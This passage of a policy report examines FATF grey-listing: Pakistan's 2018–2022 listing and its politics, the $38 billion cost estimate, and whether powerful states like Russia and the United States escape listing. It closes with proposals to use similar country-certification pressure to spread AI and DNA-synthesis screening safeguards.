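This evaluation came after the listing, so it can't have been the reason for it. But it is the best check on whether the listing was deserved, because the evaluators did not come only from the governments that had nominated Pakistan. Pakistani newspapers reported that the team included officials from China, Turkey, Indonesia and the Maldives as well as Britain and the United States, but none from India.

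### Laws and convictions

Pakistan's parliament passed more than a dozen related laws in 2020. They strengthened the penalties for money laundering, made it easier to carry out Security Council sanctions, allowed the government to help foreign prosecutors, and tightened control of religious endowments. The opposition, which controlled the Senate, rejected two of the bills that August, partly because it feared the government would use the new police powers against its critics. The government passed both bills in a joint sitting of the two houses in September.

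Officials also did a great deal of administrative work. Chowdhury reports that by early 2020 Pakistan had opened 700 terrorist-financing investigations, mapped more than 64,000 non-profit organisations and sent the FATF a 650-page report answering 150 questions. It later set up a permanent secretariat to coordinate ministries, provinces, police and the army.

The convictions attracted more attention abroad. Police arrested Hafiz Saeed in July 2019, and a court in Lahore sentenced him to five and a half years for terrorist-financing offences on 12 February 2020, four days before the FATF's meetings in Paris began. In January 2021 another court imprisoned Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi, whom India accuses of directing the Mumbai attack. Saeed received a further 31 years in April 2022. About a month later, a court convicted Sajid Mir, another suspected planner of the attack, who Pakistani officials had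 reportedly said was dead.

Most of these dates are weak evidence that Pakistan was responding to the FATF's calendar. The FATF holds three Plenaries a year, so any conviction will come within about four months of the next one, and only the timing of Saeed's first sentence is striking. The charges are better evidence of the FATF's influence. Pakistan convicted these men of raising and holding money for terrorist groups, as the plan required, and not of the Mumbai killings, which the plan did not mention.

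### The second plan and removal

By June 2021 Pakistan had met 26 of the 27 items, but the FATF kept it on the list and gave it a second plan. Geo News' *FATF lauds Pakistan's progress on countering terrorism financing* described this as a six-point plan on money laundering, but the FATF's final total of 34 items implies that the second plan had seven.

The new plan came from the 2019 evaluation and covered the most important problems Pakistan had not yet fixed. The one item left from the first plan required Pakistan to show that it was investigating and prosecuting the senior leaders and commanders of groups on the UN list.

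A year later the FATF found both plans "substantially" complete, as Newsweek Pakistan reported, and agreed to send a team to check. Pakistan's foreign minister predicted that the news would "restore confidence in Pakistan's economy" (Bhutto Zardari, 2022, *Statement by Foreign Minister Bilawal Bhutto Zardari*). The team visited around the start of September, and Pakistan's foreign office called the visit successful, according to Aaj English TV. On 21 October 2022 the Plenary removed Pakistan from the list. FATF (2022) noted that the country had finished the second plan ahead of its deadlines.

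The Asia/Pacific Group had meanwhile raised many of Pakistan's technical ratings, until the country was compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations. The ten low ratings for effectiveness stayed on record, because only a new evaluation can change them.

### Pakistan's case against the listing

Pakistan complains that its rivals used a technical body to punish it. The record supports much of this. A government that was already cutting off aid to Pakistan began the process with a request, then asked for a second discussion when the first went against it. Three years earlier, the FATF had judged Pakistan's reforms good enough to remove it from the list.

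India, Pakistan's main enemy, co-chaired the Joint Group that rated Pakistan's reforms, a conflict of interest that a court would not allow. In March 2019, Pakistan's finance minister asked the FATF to replace India as co-chair, arguing that India could not be impartial.

In June 2021, the FATF gave Pakistan another plan, although Pakistan had met 26 of the 27 items in its existing one, including 12 in the previous 16 months, during the pandemic. Pakistan had also imprisoned Saeed and Lakhvi by then, so its officials could fairly ask how many more leaders they had to convict. Asked about the decision, the FATF's president, Marcus Pleyer, replied that "we treat all countries equally", according to The News' *FATF keeps Pakistan on 'increased monitoring' list*.

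The next month, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, seemed to confirm what Pakistan had been saying. He told members of his party that Pakistan was under the FATF's lens "due to us" and "was kept in the grey list", according to Firstpost's *Centre's efforts ensured Pakistan remained in FATF's grey list* (2021). Pakistan's foreign office replied that his remark "vindicates Pakistan's longstanding stance on India's negative role in FATF", Outlook India reported.

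Jaishankar's remark is weaker evidence than it looks. The news agency ANI got it from people who had attended a private online training session, so there is no transcript. He was also a minister talking to his own party, and had good reason to claim credit. The claim is still plausible, because under the FATF's voting rules India and a few allies could have prolonged the listing without persuading everyone else.

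But they could have done the same in October 2022, when India still had its seat. *Pakistan Exits FATF Grey List* (2022), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses that the decision to remove the country was "by consensus". Either India had less power over the result than Jaishankar suggested, or it accepted that Pakistan had done enough.

### The case that Pakistan earned its listing

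The opposing view is that the FATF listed Pakistan for its own failures. Groups on the UN sanctions list had collected donations and run large charities in Pakistan for years, and the state had a legal duty to stop them. The 2019 evaluation then found failures across almost the entire system. Even if the United States had bad motives for nominating Pakistan, that would not make those findings false.

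This view also explains June 2021 better than Pakistan's does. Counting items treats them all as equally important, but the one left over was the hardest and the most relevant to why Pakistan was listed. A country can set up a currency-declaration database without upsetting anyone powerful, but the remaining item required Pakistan to prosecute commanders whom the army may have regarded as useful. Masood Azhar was still free, though a court had issued a warrant for his arrest that year.

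The second plan didn't add much to Pakistan's time on the list either. The last item of the first plan remained open until June 2022, and Pakistan finished the second plan at the same Plenary, so without the second plan it would probably still have left when it did. Pakistan can still object that the other governments took too long to accept its work on the final item. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the Joint Group meets in private.

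The order of events also suggests that the pressure worked. Saeed had been free for most of the years since the Mumbai attack, and courts had released him from house arrest more than once. He went to prison only after the FATF had listed Pakistan and threatened a harsher measure. Haqqani, who doubted that the changes would last, conceded in 2020 that Pakistan had "gone further than ever before" to comply.

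Politics helped Pakistan as well. Chowdhury writes that China, Malaysia and Turkey kept the country off the black list with their support, mainly for political reasons. China wanted Pakistan to control militants near Chinese projects in Balochistan, but it would not back punishment. By 2020 the Trump administration needed Pakistan's help to reach an agreement with the Taliban, and it no longer wanted Pakistan on the black list, though it wasn't ready to see the country leave the grey one.

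Haqqani adds that Britain and the United States expected Pakistan to cooperate more if it was monitored than if it was isolated. When the FATF extended the grey-listing in 2020, Pakistan's foreign minister celebrated because India had failed to get the country blacklisted. The government evidently feared the blacklist much more than the grey list.

The extent of the reforms outside the courts is less clear. RUSI's *Pakistan Escapes the FATF Grey List*, by Antonio Giustozzi, draws on interviews with members of the armed groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. They said the state had cut off funding to Lashkar-e-Taiba in April 2022, reduced funding to Jaish-e-Mohammed, and ordered both groups to avoid major attacks on Indian forces in Kashmir. One Lashkar-e-Taiba trainer complained that the government was serving the Americans.

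The same sources said that much of the groups' activity continued. Lashkar-e-Taiba still raised money through its charities, both groups still recruited, and Saeed could meet his men in prison. About ten trained fighters a month were still crossing into Kashmir. Azhar had been able to visit Pakistan repeatedly, and the army had advised him to spend as much time as possible in Afghanistan. These are anonymous claims by members of secretive organisations, some of them angry with the government, and outsiders cannot easily check them. If they are right, Pakistan reduced its support for the groups but met the FATF's terms without dismantling either one.

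Giustozzi suspects that the United States had another reason to be generous to Pakistan in 2022. In July an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul, and Giustozzi thinks Pakistan probably let such drones cross its territory. Neither government has confirmed this. If it is true, American goodwill may have made it easier for Pakistan to get off the list that American anger had helped put it on.

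### The $38 billion estimate

Pakistani politicians and newspapers often put the cost of grey-listing at $38 billion. The figure comes from *Bearing the Cost of Global Politics* (2021), a working paper by the economist Naafey Sardar, published by the Islamabad think tank Tabadlab. Sardar compared Pakistan's output between 2008 and 2019 with an estimate of what it would have been without the listings, and added up the losses.

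The figure therefore covers three rounds of FATF pressure over 12 years, including only the first 18 months of the 2018 to 2022 listing. People who quote it as the cost of that listing are wrong. The starting date is also a problem, because the FATF's 2008 warning about Pakistan came two years before the present grey list existed.

A loss of $38 billion over 12 years is about $3 billion a year, or a little more than 1 percent of Pakistan's economy. That is conceivable, but two of the three rounds began during financial crises. Pakistan needed an IMF rescue in November 2008, after a surge in oil and food prices and during a global crash. It needed another in July 2019, after the rupee had lost roughly 30 percent of its dollar value in 18 months. With one country and three rounds, no statistical method can reliably separate the FATF's effect from the effects of crises that large.

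The breakdown of the loss also raises doubts, because little of the loss came from foreign trade or investment. Sardar put lost exports at about $4.5 billion and lost foreign direct investment at $3.6 billion. Most of the rest was lower spending by households and the government. Spending could fall because less foreign money came in, but it also falls when a government cuts its budget and raises interest rates in a crisis, as Pakistan's did.

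Pakistan could still borrow abroad while it was listed. It sold $2 billion of dollar bonds in 2014 and $2.5 billion in 2021. Investors might have accepted lower interest from an unlisted Pakistan, so listing may still have raised its borrowing costs. But the country's troubles continued after it was removed from the list in 2022, which weakens the case for blaming them on the list. Within four months, after devastating floods and delays to its IMF loan, Pakistan's central bank had less than $3 billion in reserves and the country was close to default.

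The list affected Pakistan's finances more directly through the IMF. The fund's 2019 loan programme included measures against money laundering and terrorist financing that were meant to help Pakistan leave the list. The government could not do without the IMF's money, so it had a reason to comply even if private banks ignored the FATF.

### India's campaign to relist Pakistan

India has pressed for Pakistan's return to the list since April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. In October 2025, the FATF's president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, gave only a general warning that no formerly grey-listed country was "bulletproof" against criminals, according to IANS's *FATF warns Pakistan, says exit from 'greylist' not gives it immunity*.

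In June 2026 the FATF chose an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as its next vice-president (U.S. Treasury, 2026). His term runs from July 2026 to June 2027 (ANI, *India's FATF Vice Presidency*, 2026). India's foreign ministry called this a "major win for India" (Deccan Chronicle, *Major Win for India as Vivek Aggarwal Becomes FATF Vice President*, 2026). A vice-president can't list a country alone, but the appointment won't help persuade Pakistan that the FATF is neutral.

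Ten days after the appointment, India's ambassador to the UN defended the FATF's work as "technical, evidence-based", and said that attacks on its credibility often reflected "fear of scrutiny". Prokerala's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan's attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026) treated the remarks as a reply to Pakistan's charge that others had used the FATF as a weapon. Jaishankar's 2021 boast makes that defence harder for India to sustain.

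Indian officials were also collecting evidence. They pointed to videos of militants appearing in public and to a political party, the Pakistan Markazi Muslim League, which they call a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. *India to corner Pakistan at FATF with evidence of terrorists roaming freely* (Nanjappa, 2026) attributes most of this to unnamed officials. Such videos may show that Pakistan tolerates the militants, but the FATF would need to know who was paying them. In the Pakistani press, *India's FATF play and Pakistan's institutional answer* (Ahmed, 2026) urged the government to respond with better documentation and cleaner institutions.

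India took its case to the Plenary of 28 to 30 October 2026, focusing on Azhar, who Pakistan says is in Afghanistan. Hindustan Times' *India set to corner Pakistan on Masood Azhar issue at FATF meet* (2026) reported that India based its argument on the Taliban's recent denial of this. *FATF પ્લેનરીમાં ભારતનો હુમલો* (2026), from the Gujarati outlet Akila News, reported that India also dismissed Pakistan's offer of a 7 million rupee reward for Azhar as a show, and that several countries, which it did not name, openly backed India.

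The Plenary did not relist Pakistan. Akila News reported that the FATF's new president, Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom, said afterwards that Pakistan was in contact with the Asia/Pacific Group, which would evaluate it. According to the headline of Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026), he said Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing. He made no public judgement on Azhar.

India has two ways to get Pakistan listed again. It can wait for the evaluation. Pakistan had begun preparing a 2027 report for it by August 2026, according to Samaa TV's *Pakistan begins preparations for FATF 2027 report*. A year of observation would normally follow even very bad ratings, so this route is unlikely to lead to a listing before 2028. India could also find partners for a nomination like the one in 2018, which would skip the observation year. But a new listing needs consensus, so China would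 have to stand aside again.

### Merit and politics

Without the American nomination, Pakistan would probably still have gone on the grey list, but later. Its 2019 ratings were bad enough to send it to review, and its financial sector was far too large for the FATF to overlook. That slower process led to a separate action plan in June 2021, which is roughly when Pakistan would have been listed on its ratings alone. This suggests that politics brought the listing forward by about three years and made terrorist financing its focus. The estimate is rough because Pakistan was already reforming under pressure by 2021. Without that pressure, it might have been given a longer plan or an earlier one.

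The outcome also fell between what Pakistan's opponents and allies wanted. India wanted Pakistan on the black list but failed to get it put there, even after Pakistan had missed every deadline. China and Turkey could not keep Pakistan off the grey list or get it removed early. Governments had the most influence over discretionary decisions, such as whether to open a review or punish a country for being late. They had less influence over the assessors' ratings, which officials from rival countries had to agree on and publish.

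It is much harder to say how much of Pakistan's reform was due to the FATF. During the same years the United States suspended aid, the IMF attached conditions to its loan, China asked for action against militants, and India bombed Pakistani territory after the Pulwama attack. According to Giustozzi's account of Jaish-e-Mohammed's money, the Pakistani state stopped funding the group after the attack and started again in 2021, when Pakistan was still on the grey list and had nearly finished its first plan. Fear of war with India may have affected the state's treatment of the group more than the list did.

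The evidence for the FATF's influence is stronger for the laws and trials, because they closely match the action plan and none of the other governments had spelled them out in such detail. The coming evaluation can test how well they have lasted. If Pakistani prosecutors have brought no important terrorist-financing case since October 2022, Haqqani's prediction will seem right. New convictions of senior commanders without a deadline would be good evidence against it.

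## Do powerful states escape listing?

Wealth and powerful friends do not reliably keep a country off the grey list. The FATF has listed G20 members, a NATO ally and several rich financial centres. But it has never put a G7 country or a permanent member of the UN Security Council on either of its current lists. Critics attribute this to political protection, and Russia is a fairly clear case. The United States has not needed protection so far, because its evaluation scores are much too high to trigger a review.

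### What a fair test needs

Critics often start by counting where the listed countries are. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* did this for a 2025 version of the grey list and found 12 African countries, but only three jurisdictions in the "Global North": Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. A count like this can't establish unequal treatment, because it has at least three possible explanations:

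- worse systems: the listed countries have weaker laws and enforcement
- selection rules: the FATF's published criteria pick out some weak countries and pass over others, for example because their financial sectors are small
- political protection: governments use their votes and influence to keep themselves or their friends off the list

A fair test would compare countries with similar ratings and financial sectors to see whether FATF members and the allies of powerful states were listed less often, but nobody appears to have published one.

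The closest evidence comes from *Data Dive* (2023) by VIXIO, which sells regulatory information. VIXIO converted each country's 51 ratings into a score out of 153, including up to 33 points for effectiveness. China and Malta both scored 10 for effectiveness, yet the FATF listed Malta in 2021 and never listed China. Kenya scored 2 and was not listed at the time, while Madagascar scored zero and had never been listed. VIXIO concluded that the ratings give "little to no indication" of which countries will be listed.

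Much of this inconsistency can be explained. The FATF counts poor ratings rather than adding up points. Malta had ten moderate or low ratings for effectiveness, while China had eight, one fewer than the nine that can trigger a review. Kenya was not yet on the list because its evaluation was less than a year old, and the FATF listed it in February 2024. Bulgaria, another of VIXIO's examples, was listed in October 2023. Madagascar probably stayed off because its financial sector is small. Most of the 13 countries that scored zero had never been listed either, so the pattern doesn't look like favouritism towards powerful states.

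VIXIO's data also have gaps. VIXIO counted 51 countries grey-listed since 2010, but the FATF had publicly identified 98 jurisdictions by the time of that count. VIXIO also missed Greece when it said only two EU countries had ever been listed.

Still, China passed only narrowly. It would have failed if the Plenary had lowered one more of its effectiveness ratings from substantial to moderate. It also had 18 poor technical ratings, when the limit was 20, and would have failed under the present limit of 15. If powerful countries do get favours, one would be hard to detect in a borderline rating.

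### Bias in the ratings

In *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2021), Charles Littrell, an official at the Central Bank of The Bahamas, looked for bias in the ratings of 106 countries. He found that the United States ranked 77th for technical compliance (its laws) but 4th for effectiveness (its results). Australia, Canada and New Zealand had similar gaps. Small islands showed the opposite pattern, with Vanuatu ranking 9th for technical compliance and 102nd for effectiveness.

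Littrell then ran regressions on the 61 countries with white or black majorities. He found that black-majority countries ranked 22 places lower for effectiveness than white-majority ones, after adjusting for national income, income per person, technical rank and whether the country was a small island or one of the four English-speaking former colonies above. He found no clear racial difference in technical compliance, where assessors have less discretion.

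Biased assessors would produce this pattern. But countries with weak courts and police would also have good laws and poor results, and Littrell had no separate measure of how well those institutions worked. The sample is small for so many variables, and he concedes that critics could accuse him of "data torture". The four former colonies' advantage in effectiveness was not statistically significant in the regressions, though four countries are too few to settle the matter. His employer had a stake in the question, because the FATF had grey-listed The Bahamas from 2018 to 2020.

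Lee, Fracassi and Roukny found that a country's wealth and size were the main predictors of its ratings. They suggest that a working system has high fixed costs, which a small or poor country struggles to pay. That supports the explanation that these countries get lower ratings because their systems are worse. But the study used the FATF's own ratings to measure compliance, so a bias towards rich countries would look the same in its data. A better test would be to give experts the evidence from past evaluations with the countries' names removed, and compare their ratings with the published ones.

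### Members and rich centres on the list

Littrell also pointed out that no FATF member was on the grey list in April 2021. That was partly because of timing. Nine members were still waiting for their evaluations in that round, and another member, Iceland, had left the list six months earlier. Within two years, the FATF added Türkiye and South Africa, also members, to the list.

| Jurisdiction | Standing | Time on the grey list |
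|---|---|---|
| Iceland | FATF and NATO member | October 2019 to October 2020 |
| Malta | EU member | June 2021 to June 2022 |
| Türkiye | FATF, G20 and NATO member | October 2021 to June 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | Rich financial centre, security partner of the United States | March 2022 to February 2024 |
| South Africa | FATF and G20 member | February 2023 to October 2025 |
| Kuwait | Rich oil exporter, security partner of the United States | Since February 2026 |

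Türkiye and South Africa had seats in the Plenary, where a new listing needs consensus, so in principle each could have blocked its own listing, but neither did. A member that tried would have had to defend its poor ratings to every other delegation, and might have been suspended instead.

The FATF listed the Emirates just as they were becoming more useful to people avoiding sanctions. VinciWorks' *EU defies FATF to keep UAE on money laundering grey list* describes Russian oligarchs moving wealth into Dubai's property market after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments had good reason to want the Emirates to tighten their controls. If those governments wanted their ally listed, the listing is weak evidence that the FATF is neutral.

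Some older examples of favouritism also no longer hold. Chowdhury complained in 2020 that the Cayman Islands had escaped listing despite bad reviews, but they were listed by February 2021. He also cited Denmark, which was not listed even though Danske Bank's Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion in suspect payments. The FATF rates whole systems, so even a very large scandal does not by itself lead to a listing.

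### The United States and hidden owners

In 2016 assessors gave the United States a low rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, was meant to fix this by requiring companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them. Reporting began in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only some foreign companies still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners.

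The FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, and Pycraft (2026) quotes its main findings in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. The ratings for company ownership and for supervising businesses outside finance are still low, the latter because lawyers, accountants and estate agents remain outside most of the rules. Assessors estimated that about 11,667 foreign companies a year would report under the narrower rule, whereas the original law was meant to cover 32 million companies. They said the United States "did not demonstrate" that the narrower rule was proportionate to its risks.

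But the other nine effectiveness ratings are high or substantial, and two low ratings are not enough on their own. Ten of the 40 technical ratings are poor, well below the limit of 15. The FATF put the country under enhanced follow-up, as its rules require, so the result needs no political explanation.

The rules themselves do suit the United States, because each of the 11 outcomes on which countries are rated counts equally, however much money is at stake. A low rating on hidden ownership counts the same for the United States as for Monaco, although hidden ownership in the United States can conceal far more criminal money. At the end of 2018, American firms managed an estimated 57 percent of the money held by the world's 500 largest asset managers, according to Littrell.

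The FATF's treatment of the United States will be the real test of favouritism. The FATF has given the country three years to restore reporting on American owners, which the Treasury has just permanently abolished. FinCEN also plans to delete the data it has already collected on Americans, citing privacy and security. If the United States does nothing, the other members can apply the usual measures, up to suspension. They could also try to list it through a nomination, since dismantling laws is one of the grounds, but the United States could refuse to join the consensus.

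Even if the FATF managed to list a powerful state, the listing might have little effect. A bank in New York can close a Kenyan bank's dollar account, but few foreign banks could stop using dollars in response to FATF criticism of the United States.

### Russia, suspended but never grey-listed

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and FATF (2026) still marks Russia as suspended in its list of members. The suspension keeps Russia out of the FATF's meetings, but it comes with no instruction for banks to check Russian customers more closely. Russia also remains in its regional body, the Eurasian Group.

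Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to go further. Its October 2024 dossier covered Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea, the Wagner mercenary group, terrorist financing through cryptocurrency and the laundering of money from stolen grain and minerals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024). Buying weapons from North Korea breaks Security Council sanctions, and the FATF asks every country to enforce the Council's sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes.

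The Plenary refused Ukraine's request to blacklist Russia. UNN's *FATF refuses to blacklist Russia at Ukraine's request* cites a Reuters report that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa opposed the request. Artemchuk (2024), in *Global financial watchdog FATF once again refuses to include Russia*, also lists Brazil as an opponent and says that members postponed the request so that Ukraine could collect more evidence. No other formal reason is on record. South Africa was itself on the grey list at the time.

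Ukraine's government instead blames Russian pressure. In 2023 its Ministry of Finance, in *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*, accused Moscow of threatening to change trade and defence deals with India, and of invoking trade relations to win over China and Saudi Arabia. Ukraine is at war with Russia and published no proof of the threats, but Reuters named all three countries among the opponents of listing Russia a year later. They also had their own reasons to protect their trade with Russia, so they may have opposed listing without being threatened.

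In November 2026 Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that Russia had been nominated for the lists 14 times, for purely political reasons and with no formal basis. She added that Russia had come out of its 2019 evaluation among the top five countries, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026).

She is right that Russia's scores would not have led to a review. But nominations exist for conduct that an old evaluation doesn't cover, and most of what Ukraine complains about happened after 2019. Pakistan went from nomination to listing in about four months in 2018, after China and the Gulf states dropped their objections. Shah (2021) argues in *The geopolitics of Pakistan’s 2018 greylisting by the Financial Action Task Force* that members disregarded FATF procedures to list Pakistan quickly. The best explanation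 for why Russia has not been listed is that its friends have not dropped their objections.

Russia still takes the threat of listing seriously. Polyakova said the central bank was preparing for an evaluation in 2028 because Russia's trade with friendly countries depended on it. Western sanctions do not bind banks in those countries, but a listing might make them more cautious.

### The European Union's separate list

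The EU's list is a useful comparison because the EU can list countries without China's or India's agreement. It has added Russia, which the FATF would not do. *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів* (2026), a partner-supplied item in the Ukrainian outlet Daily News, reports that European banks are increasingly blocking accounts and checking customers with Russian passports. Sanctions were already pushing banks to do this, so the list may have had little additional effect.

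The EU had much less success when it tried to list its own partners. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a list of 23 jurisdictions that included Saudi Arabia and four US territories: American Samoa, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The US and Saudi governments protested. The next month, EU member governments unanimously rejected the list, saying that the Commission had not used a transparent process. The list never took effect, although Chowdhury mentioned it in 2020 as if it were in force.

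The governments' objection had some merit, since the Commission had given the countries little chance to respond. The FATF's process begins with an evaluation, and a country leaves the list only after several years of engagement, according to the former FATF official David Lewis. This long process makes it harder for a government to dismiss a listing as an insult, and harder for allies to defend that government. The EU's list also covers only countries outside the EU, so Malta, Croatia and Bulgaria could not appear on it, though all three went on the FATF's grey list.

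### How far listing reaches

Listing works on middle powers and rich financial centres that fail their evaluations, even those with a seat in the Plenary. Allies seem willing to let a country go on the grey list when outside experts have found real faults and the country has agreed to fix them, but they resist harsher measures much more. Since the present system began in 2007, the FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, as Case-Ruchala and Nance noted in 2021 and the October 2026 lists confirm. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions.

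Allies can protect a country from listing only as long as they are willing to keep objecting. Their support also matters less when a country comes under review because of poor evaluation ratings, since the review continues until the members agree to end it. So far, Russia's supporters have only had to refuse a nomination. If Russia failed its evaluation in 2028, they would have to persuade every other member to end the review, though they could still block the listing itself.

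A great power can do that for itself. But Russia was on the FATF's first blacklist from 2000 to 2002, when it was financially weak and not yet a member.

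## The case for listing countries over AI and biology safeguards

Several researchers and former officials want governments to use pressure like that of the FATF's lists to spread safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals cover advanced AI in general, and biological weapons are only one of the dangers they address. But biology may be the easiest place to start, because an international standard already exists for one important safeguard, screening orders for synthetic DNA.

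### What countries would have to enforce

AI could make biological weapons easier to produce in two main ways. A general model, such as a chatbot, could give a beginner advice that once required an expert. A specialised model trained on biological data could help with design work. In either case, a person would still need physical materials, which might include made-to-order DNA or RNA. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of American biosecurity, discuss controls on general models, specialised models and synthetic DNA separately. In general terms, the duties would be as follows:

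- Developers of general AI models would test them for dangerous biological abilities before release and add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests.
- Developers of specialised biological models would limit access to the most capable ones to users whose identity and purpose they had checked.
- Makers of DNA and RNA would check what each customer ordered and who the customer was, a practice called synthesis screening.

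These AI and biology obligations would fall mainly on companies and laboratories. A listing body would judge governments on whether they had passed and enforced the necessary laws, as the FATF judges them on their regulation of banks.

### The law in December 2026

Governments have turned only some of these duties into law, and the four most important jurisdictions have chosen different ones.

| Jurisdiction | Testing and safeguards for general AI models | Synthesis screening |
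|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal law; California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Condition of federal research funding; bills in Congress would cover all suppliers |
| European Union | Law | No EU-wide duty; the European Commission proposed one in December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by a government institute | Government guidance |
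| China | Law requires security assessments of many public services, mainly over content; guidance on weapons risks is voluntary | Mainly company practice |

The EU has gone furthest in regulating AI models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code helps developers show compliance and lists biological weapons among the risks to examine.

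None of the four has a law written specifically for specialised biological models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably miss most of them, because each does a narrow range of tasks. Control over access therefore depends mostly on the developers, many of them university researchers who are used to publishing their work.

The United States has the most detailed screening rules. A 2024 framework required federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days to write it. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a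 security think tank.

Under the policy, suppliers to federally funded laboratories must screen orders with software that a government standards agency has checked. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The agency will test suppliers with trial orders rather than rely on their word. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal research money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

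It does not cover private buyers, and *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills would close this gap, but neither has passed. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules.

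Britain's October 2024 guidance has a wider scope but less force. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), it applies to all British users and suppliers, whoever funds them. It asks suppliers to verify customers' identities for every order and have them update their details every 18 months.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) finds that no binding global standard requires every maker of synthetic nucleic acids to screen in the same way. Governments that wanted one could start from ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard for such screening. No country has to adopt it, but a club of governments could press it on others,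 as the G7 did with the FATF Recommendations.

### Why one country's weak rules matter to others

If a DNA maker in Britain refuses a suspicious order, the customer can try a maker in a country with no screening rules, so the refusal achieves little. *Strengthening global biosecurity* says that the checks on an order can depend more on where the customer places it than on how risky it is.

Screening also costs money, so careful suppliers compete with suppliers that skip it. The leading makers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on voluntary safeguards, but they cannot make other companies join. This helps explain why an industry might ask for regulation. NTI reports that major American makers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. In GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, biologists and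 AI developers also ask legislators to make screening compulsory.

A large market could spread screening without any list of countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) says that American rules on market access may lead suppliers elsewhere to screen for commercial reasons. This is Drezner's argument about large markets applied to DNA. Such rules should work well for a foreign company with many American customers. But a company that sells only at home would have no reason to change, and an exporter might screen only its American orders. Listing would put pressure on these companies' governments, which can regulate every supplier in the country.

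The case is similar for AI models, since people can use a model from almost anywhere once its developer puts it online. A government can punish a developer on its own territory but has much less power over one abroad. Developers also worry that a rival will overtake them if they spend longer on testing. A common rule would reduce that worry only if it covered the rival too.

### An organisation that certifies countries

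The most detailed plan is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that government's laws met a common standard and whether the government could enforce them. The plan excludes military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect slower progress.

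Participating governments would enforce the standard by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to such countries. Suppose a Malaysian company uses an AI model to design car parts for export to Germany. Germany would admit the parts only if the developer had trained the model in a certified country. The Malaysian company would have a reason to avoid models trained in uncertified countries, even if Malaysia had no AI developers of its own.

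The design borrows from three existing bodies:

- Aviation: The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards.
- Shipping: The International Maritime Organization, also part of the UN, audits states too. Ports elsewhere may detain ships from a state that falls short or refuse to let them in.
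- Finance: The FATF rates results as well as laws, and names the countries that fall short.

The aviation example is encouraging because rivals use the same standards. China, for instance, recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the aviation agency's minimum requirements. But Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons.

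The proposed organisation would be much tougher than the FATF in one respect, because every country would be uncertified until it passed. The FATF lists a country only after it fails. The penalty would be a legal ban rather than a warning that banks may ignore, so the organisation would not depend on the disputed claim that markets punish listed countries.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic version of this enforcement, in which each government decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries, and a strong version, in which a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Under the strong version, a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to get the rules changed, which is harder than quietly doing nothing. The FATF has a weaker form of this requirement, since it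 rates countries on whether they act on its calls for countermeasures. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that, under the strong version, other countries might abandon their own restrictions if a very large market left.

Trager and colleagues support the link with trade by citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that trade penalties make treaties work, because governments may agree to them mostly on subjects where they already intend to comply.

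### Licences, secrets and small states

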